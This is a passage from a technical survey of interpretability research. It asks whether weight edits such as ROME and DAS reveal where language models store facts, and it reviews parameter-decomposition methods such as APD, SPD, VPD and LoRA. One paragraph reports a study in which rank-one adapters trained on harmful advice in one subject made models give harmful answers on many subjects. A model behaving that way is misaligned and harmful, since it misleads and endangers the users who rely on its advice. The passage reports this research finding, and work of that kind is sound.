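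$$Wx - (v^{T}x)\,Wv = (W - Wv\,v^{T})\,x$$

A rank-one change to $W$, with $-Wv$ as the column and $v^{T}$ as the row, would have exactly the same effect. Makelov and colleagues looked for the $v$ that best imitated each ROME edit and found close matches in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of $v$ that $W$ maps to zero, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Conversely, they proved that for any one-dimensional copy between two prompts, some rank-one edit changes the layer's output in the same way at that token.

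The shape of the matrix makes this possible. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 independent directions in its input have no effect on the layer's output. A subject's key can differ from other keys along these directions. The row in ROME's update can detect that unused difference, and the column can convert it into a signal for a new answer. Similarly, in the copying network, changing unit 1's outgoing weight from 0 to 1 doubles the output, although unit 1 had no effect before the change.

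An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can legitimately create a new pathway. Its success therefore doesn't show that the layer already held the fact. According to Makelov and colleagues, such new pathways explain why ROME works in layers where tracing finds little.

### The reply, and the part that exceeds the whole

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output is a poor test, because it can also reject a unit that the network uses. In the copying network, the direction of unit 3 is (0, 0, 1). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

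However, this result depends on keeping the shortened vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the original code did, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss worse. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

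Their broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. Earlier layers determine how activations vary, and there is no reason to expect that variation to be confined to directions that affect later layers. Even a genuine representation will usually have a component in directions that don't affect them, so they see such cases as ordinary facts about geometry and reject the word "illusion".

They also question the experiments. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The right name's lead can shrink by a large percentage even when the probabilities barely change. For example, if its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25% and the wrong name's rises from 49.5% to 49.75%, the lead halves. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial effects matter because several components often share a signal, and three components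 of this strength would together reverse the answer.

For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could simply learn to produce the second fact's answer and would probably not work for any other pair. This is a good objection to using DAS that way, but it also applies to ROME, which searches for a value that produces one chosen answer for one subject. If the objection holds, a successful ROME edit doesn't show where the original fact was stored.

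Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, returned to the dispute using the effect of copying the whole state at the same place as a reference, which requires no training. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect. In the copying network, copying along the direction (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4. Copying along the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0) sets unit 2 to −2 and lowers the output by 4, so copying both units leaves the output unchanged.

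DAS often finds such parts because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the answer becomes more confident. In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing a direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across 14 models, most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. At most sites inside the networks, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state, even at some sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect. ROME also uses cross-entropy when it searches for a value, so the strength of an edit may depend more on the search than on the layer.

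### Optimised edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) begins with a case where the evidence for a location looked strong. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, made Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, answer more truthfully. It used probes to pick the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than applying the same procedure to 16 randomly chosen heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

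But the method calculates its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. A head with a poor probe will probably also get a poor vector, so the random heads may have failed because of bad edits. To give every location a fair chance, the researchers searched for the best edit it allowed:

1. They turned the dataset, TruthfulQA, into pairs of true and false answers to the same question.
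2. They trained rank-one changes to the attention layers' output weights to make the true answers more likely relative to the false ones.
3. They restricted the vectors that these changes added to the outputs of the chosen heads.

With these edits, training only the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked about as well as training without the restriction. So did training many of the random sets, including ones that had looked useless before. The researchers then trained 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, training the single head was as effective as training the whole set, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

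So even a very small edit with nearly the best possible effect doesn't identify a unique location. The heads chosen by the probes did slightly better on one measure, the probabilities the model assigned to ready-made answers. They may therefore have some special role in judging statements, but they had none in controlling what the model wrote.

The experiment concerns a general tendency in one model and edits attention heads rather than MLP layers. Many heads might push a model towards cautious, truthful answers, while naming a particular city requires more specific information. Edits to the other 19 single heads worked less well, so location does limit what an edit can achieve. But the same method of comparison applies to facts, and ROME's success in nearly every layer of GPT-J is the same kind of result.

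### What survives an edit

If an edit replaced the stored answer, the old answer should be hard to recover. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets the same 10% of the edited matrix's weights in GPT-2 XL to zero, whichever fact ROME had changed. On 1,700 facts not used in training, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of cases, and the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77%.

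One mask could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of unseen facts, so the information must have survived elsewhere in the weights. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer outputs a signal about 35 times as strong as normal, and that later attention layers respond heavily to it. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it. This is good evidence that the edit doesn't replace the old fact, but it doesn't show where that fact is stored. The edited matrix still contains most of its original weights along with the added ones, so the fact could be there, in other layers or in both.

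The new fact may also be stored differently from the old one. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts are more easily lost in further training than facts learned in the usual way, and suggests that edited facts are more concentrated in one layer. If so, a successful edit shows where the editor put the new fact, but the original might be spread over many layers.

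Researchers could test the inference directly if they knew where a fact was stored. To create such a case, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models on personal details of 1,200 invented people, in six groups. Training on text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. They then applied existing unlearning methods and measured how well the pattern of weight changes distinguished the right weights from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

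When email addresses were removed from the 1-billion-weight model, SimNPO suppressed them almost as well as a method that was given in advance the weights to change. But SimNPO scored only 0.515 for location, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. AlphaEdit and another method that selects where to edit were no more precise. After further training on other people's details, more of the removed addresses resurfaced with all three ordinary methods than with the informed method. For phone and driving licence numbers, though, SimNPO was as robust as the informed method.

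When facts were scattered over random weights, so that their location was known, a method could change the model's answers while mostly missing those weights. The results also suggest that location matters for removing a fact permanently, even if it matters little for changing an answer. This setup is artificial, though, and ordinary training may store facts quite differently.

### What would make an edit good evidence

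A successful edit is better evidence of where a fact is stored when researchers compare it with edits at other sites that have the same rank, a similar size and an equally thorough search for the best change. If only one site works, or one works much better for this fact than for other facts, the location helps explain the success. Without these comparisons, reporting the best site shows only that an edit is possible there.

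The edit should also change the answers to questions that depend on the fact. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes models with a separate memory divided into experts. For each fact, one expert dominated recall, and interventions on the wrong expert did not change the answer. The study also checked whether the model reads from the same expert when a question needs the fact as its second step. If it does, an edit to that expert can be expected to change the answer to the longer question too. But an edit that changes both answers could still have created a new store that the model happens to read for several questions, so this test alone doesn't show where the fact was originally stored.

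Showing that a fact is stored at a particular site therefore also requires evidence from the unedited model. If the fact is stored there, copying the site's whole state from another prompt should affect the answer, and disabling the site should damage recall of this fact more than recall of comparable facts. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that an intervention for a different problem worked mainly in the first third of a small model's layers, but it doesn't claim that the original failure arose there.

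Redundancy, which Méloux and colleagues discuss as "overdetermination", complicates the test, so researchers have to disable groups of sites as well as single ones. Another useful control would be to repeat the edit after randomising the proposed layer's weights. If the edit still worked, its success couldn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

Most of these tests apply to neurons as well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that copying individual neurons is often a special case of DAS with unrotated axes. One advantage of neurons is that copying a single neuron's normal value can't combine an ignored part with an inactive one. In the copying network, neither unit 1 nor unit 2 has any effect when copied alone. But this protection disappears when researchers force a neuron to an unusual value. Setting unit 2 to 2 changes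 the output from 1 to 5, although the network never uses that unit. Experiments that multiply activations by 4 or reverse their sign need caution for the same reason.

Claims about neurons also need controls that use equally strong interventions. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted the activations of neurons that seemed specific to one language in Llama-3.1-8B, then shifted the same number of random neurons in the same layers by the same amount, relative to their normal variation. Shifting the random neurons had about 1% of the effect and damaged the target language no more than other languages. This is much stronger evidence than Dai and colleagues' comparison with random neurons that were probably almost inactive. It still doesn't rule out that searching for the best intervention on other neurons would be equally effective,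 as it was for attention heads.

Which consequences researchers need to test depends on the claim. If a neuron promotes "John" for both a program and a Gospel author, every test can show that the model uses it to produce the word. To claim that the neuron stores a fact about either one, researchers would have to show that changing it also changes answers that depend on the fact but don't contain "John".

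## Low-rank pieces of weights as units of explanation

An editing method such as ROME adds a rank-one piece to a weight matrix. Researchers can also look for the rank-one pieces that a trained model's weight matrix already contains. If a model needs only a few of these pieces for any one text, they might be better units of explanation than neurons or learned features.

The main argument for using pieces of weights as units is that weights help carry out a network's computation, while activations are its results. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the weights themselves. Goodfire's summary of the work argues that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them. Braun and colleagues accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is longer than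 necessary and full of polysemantic units. Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. They expect a single direction in the space of all the weights to hold that fact. Removing that direction should change the output when the model uses the fact, but not otherwise.

Many different sets of rank-one pieces add up to the same matrix, and the neurons provide one such set. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, gives another, with no more pieces than the matrix's rank. The pentagon model described earlier stores five concepts in a matrix of rank two, so this method would give at most two pieces, too few to have one per concept. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than the rank and uses training to choose among the possible sets.

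### How the pieces are trained

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method from Braun and colleagues, has three aims. The pieces should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be simple. A piece can span every matrix in the network. Training repeats these steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output on the current inputs.
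2. Keep the $k$ pieces with the highest estimates and train them to reproduce the network's output without the others.
3. Penalise high rank in the pieces kept, and any difference between the sum of all the pieces and the original weights.

Each piece takes as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to choose $k$ in advance, and gradient estimates can be poor. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems with a method called SPD. It splits each matrix separately into rank-one parts:

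$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

The row $v_c^{T}$ determines what a part reads, and the column $u_c$ determines what it writes. Small additional networks predict each part's importance $g_c$ on each input, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while a part with importance 0 can end up fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. The output should stay the same in every case, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

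Switching the unimportant parts off completely would allow parts that the network doesn't have. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers, one for "French" and one for "legal", and two parts each copy one number. Training could add a third part that turns (1, 1), the input for a French contract, into (1, 1) by itself. If only this part were marked as important, each French contract would need one important part instead of two. But if the random numbers leave the other two parts on, the output becomes (2, 2). The requirement therefore discourages the kind of "French contract" unit that an SAE can learn.

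Randomly chosen values of $r_c$ rarely include the combination that damages the output most. VPD, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), also searches for the most damaging values and trains the parts to limit the damage. It puts whatever the parts don't cover into a remainder, which it treats as unimportant on every input.

### Toy models with known answers

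The first tests used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers thought they knew:

| Network | Expected pieces | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five concepts in two dimensions | One per concept | Right directions, but about 11% too short | Right directions, with lengths within 1% |
| The same, with an extra matrix that copies its input | Five, plus two for the extra matrix | Failed | Found all seven |
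| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons | 100 in the first matrix; unclear in the second | 100 in each matrix | 100 in the first; one block of rank 50 in the second |
| Functions spread over two layers | One per function in the first matrices | Mostly found, with some mixtures | Found |

The third network is the most relevant to neurons. It has to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so it can't give each function its own neuron. Instead, it uses several neurons for each function and reuses them for others. Both methods found one piece of the first matrix for each function, whereas listing the neurons would have given 50 polysemantic units.

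APD and SPD gave different answers for the second matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure which answer was right. They think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$. But SPD also split the matrix into roughly one part per function when they set its penalty on importance too high. The reconstruction error then rose, which gave them a reason to reject that setting. In a language model, researchers would have to rely on such signs alone.

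### A small language model, taken apart

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of them. About 10,000 parts remained in use after training, and on average 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token. The model has 12,288 neurons, so the number of parts is not much smaller than the number of neurons, but the parts also cover the attention layers.

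Each part of an MLP matrix takes 3,840 numbers to write down, and each part of an attention matrix takes 1,536. The 205 parts needed for a token therefore take fewer than 800,000 numbers, or less than 3% of the 28 million weights. All 10,000 parts together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, which may be more than the weights they describe.

These parts only roughly reproduce the model's predictions:

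| What runs | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the probability of the right token typically falls by about a fifth. The last column uses a measure that Bushnaq had earlier used to criticise SAEs. By that measure, inserting an SAE into a single layer could do as much damage as VPD does, or more. VPD does well by comparison because it replaces every layer at once, although comparisons between different models are rough.

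Removing some combinations of the parts that VPD marks as unimportant can also severely disrupt the model's output. A 20-step search found masks that changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, already above the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues required to count a group of neurons as necessary. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance isn't desirable, because a determined search can exploit faint interference in circuits that the model isn't really using. They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough, and suggest asking which removals a researcher would realistically want to make. That test is reasonable for editing but less satisfactory for their larger aim of combining explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, which relies on parts from one explanation not disturbing another.

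In other respects the parts did well. In one test, a language model read several passages, all but one of which activated the same unit, and had to pick the exception. It did about as well with VPD parts as with units from transcoders trained in the usual way, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. VPD also used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts when the researchers varied the number available eightfold, while transcoders used nearly all the units they were given.

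The clearest advantage is in attention, where there are no neurons to study. Attention layers have several heads, each of which separately determines which earlier tokens to read from. Researchers had usually treated the head as the unit. Using VPD, researchers found a part of one matrix that works with a part of another to make several heads attend to recent tokens. When they removed the first part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Describing any single head would have covered only a fraction of this mechanism.

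### Larger models, one matrix at a time

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the largest model in these studies, Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, but decomposes only one of its matrices. Its method, ASPD, links each rank-one part to one learned feature of the activations, and the part runs only when that feature is active. ASPD trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD trains on the model's final output.

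In a similar odd-one-out test, where guessing would score 0.20, ASPD scored 0.57 on the Qwen matrix and VPD scored 0.22. Cao and colleagues then removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature. Removing ASPD's parts concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing random parts, while removing VPD's parts did slightly worse than random. These results suggest that VPD doesn't transfer easily to one matrix deep inside a large model, although its designers might have tuned it better.

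ASPD drops the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, because including them had mixed or negative effects on the scores. Without these requirements, the parts could reproduce a matrix's output on ordinary text through a different computation from the matrix's own. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so ASPD builds on learned features as much as it replaces them.

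The decomposition covered all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small. In the MLP of layer 7, one part of the first matrix responds to NBC, ABC and Fox, and interacts most strongly with a part of the second matrix that is active in news contexts more generally. This interaction is measured by a correlation score, which suggests a path from particular broadcasters to news in general but doesn't prove that the model depends on it. The evidence is stronger for a pair of attention parts in the task about John and Mary, because deleting them from the weights largely suppressed the expected attention pattern.

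### What a rank-one adapter shows

Low-rank pieces also appear when researchers train a small change to a finished model. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the change has rank at most $r$. With $r = 1$, the change is one column times one row, as in ROME, except that gradient descent finds the column and the row from examples.

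In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models with rank-one adapters on harmful advice about one subject, and the models then gave harmful answers on many subjects. This shows that adding one direction at the point where the adapter acts is enough to bring out the behaviour, and that the rest of the model can do whatever else the behaviour needs.

A rank-one adapter that produces a behaviour doesn't show that the original model holds that behaviour in one direction, because researchers choose the rank before training and the added vector can affect any number of neurons in later layers. The adapter's position isn't good evidence of where the model holds the behaviour either, since Wang and Veitch found that trained rank-one changes worked at several randomly chosen attention heads.

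A weight change $BA$ of rank two or more can be split into pieces in many ways. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $B$ with $BM$ and $A$ with $M^{-1}A$ gives exactly the same change. A single column of $B$ in a rank-two adapter therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas the vectors in a rank-one adapter are fixed except for their scale and sign.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared a learned adapter with an edit to one of the model's own parts. They had found a part of the second MLP matrix in layer 2 that matters when the model begins an emoticon, for example after a colon. They added a multiple of the token vector for "o" to this part's column, so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". They then trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to do the same thing with as few side effects as possible:

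| Adapter trained on | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Better than the edit | Worse than the edit |
| 947 examples | Better than the edit | Better than the edit |

The edit worked without any training on emoticons, which is evidence that the part does what its label suggests. But the researchers admit that they picked a favourable case, and the adapters used examples that the decomposition had found. The better adapter also shows that the most precise change to a behaviour need not correspond to the model's own parts.

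### Choosing among decompositions

If many sums fit the same matrix, a decomposition could depend more on the method than on the model. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times from different random starts and matched each part with the most similar part from another run. The average similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means the same direction.

That number is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their columns multiplied by the similarity of their rows. Between VPD runs, the columns had an average similarity of 0.48 and the rows 0.52. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored lower, at 0.44 and 0.35. But transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, scored 0.81 and 0.61, so the agreement between VPD runs is still low.

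The researchers reply that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than getting the same parts each time. If so, VPD parts can still be useful, but each part is one valid description of a mechanism rather than the mechanism itself. Neurons don't have this problem because the model defines them.

Another objection is that the method builds in its own idea of what is simple. Rank alone is not enough, since one rank-one part can combine two jobs that never occur together. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a part seemed to do one job when its reading was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. Goodfire's audit of neurons had handled the same problem by counting the two signs separately. VPD instead adds a penalty for parts that are important often. For a part that is fully important on $s$ tokens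 of a batch, the penalty is proportional to

$$s \log_2(1 + s)$$

The formula gives a penalty of about 4,480 for one part that is important on 500 tokens and a total of about 3,990 for two parts that are important on 250 tokens each, so splitting the part lowers the penalty by 11%. The researchers partly justify the formula with an argument about how precisely a frequently used part must be specified, but they chose it largely because it worked. They say they have no principled measure of how simple a part's computation is.

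Another obstacle is the amount of compute VPD needs. It processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the small model was trained on. Each step also involves several passes through the model and a second transformer, which predicts importances and has a running vector more than twice as wide as the model's. The method may come to need less compute, but researchers can examine the neurons of any model without training anything.

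### A rank-one part and a neuron

The two kinds of unit differ most in where the nonlinearity sits:

| Unit | What it reads | What it writes | Nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One direction of the residual stream, or two with a gate | One direction of the residual stream | Between reading and writing |
| Part of the first MLP matrix | One direction of the residual stream | The input sums of many neurons | After the part |
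| Part of the second MLP matrix | A weighted combination of neuron activations | One direction of the residual stream | Before the part |

A neuron without a gate is in effect two rank-one parts with a nonlinearity between them. The part in the first matrix writes only to that neuron, and the part in the second reads only from it. A learned part can involve many neurons, so it can capture a mechanism that no single neuron contains, as in the toy network with 100 functions. But a part is linear, so it cannot by itself implement a rule such as "fire only if the total is positive".

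This matters when two parts write to the same neuron. Suppose one part adds 2 to the input sum of a ReLU neuron and another adds −3. Alone, the first would give an activation of 2 and the second would give 0. Together they add −1, which gives an activation of 0 rather than 2, the sum of the separate activations. Someone who knew what each part reads and writes would still have to work out what happens at each neuron the parts share.

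Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their explanations are incomplete for this reason. They trace how strongly one part influences another, but don't describe the function that connects the two. They expect the problem to be manageable, because a network that ran unrelated mechanisms through the same neurons at the same time would corrupt its own results.

As a first check, the researchers measured how often pairs of parts in the first MLP matrices were important on the same token and wrote to the same neurons. In the first layer, most pairs overlapped little. Many of the strong overlaps were within groups of related parts, or involved a few parts that overlapped with almost all the others. The second layer had many more overlaps, which they think may mean the decomposition went wrong there. This crude measure doesn't show how much any overlap affects the model's output. For now, an explanation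 of an MLP layer in terms of rank-one parts still has to include the neurons.
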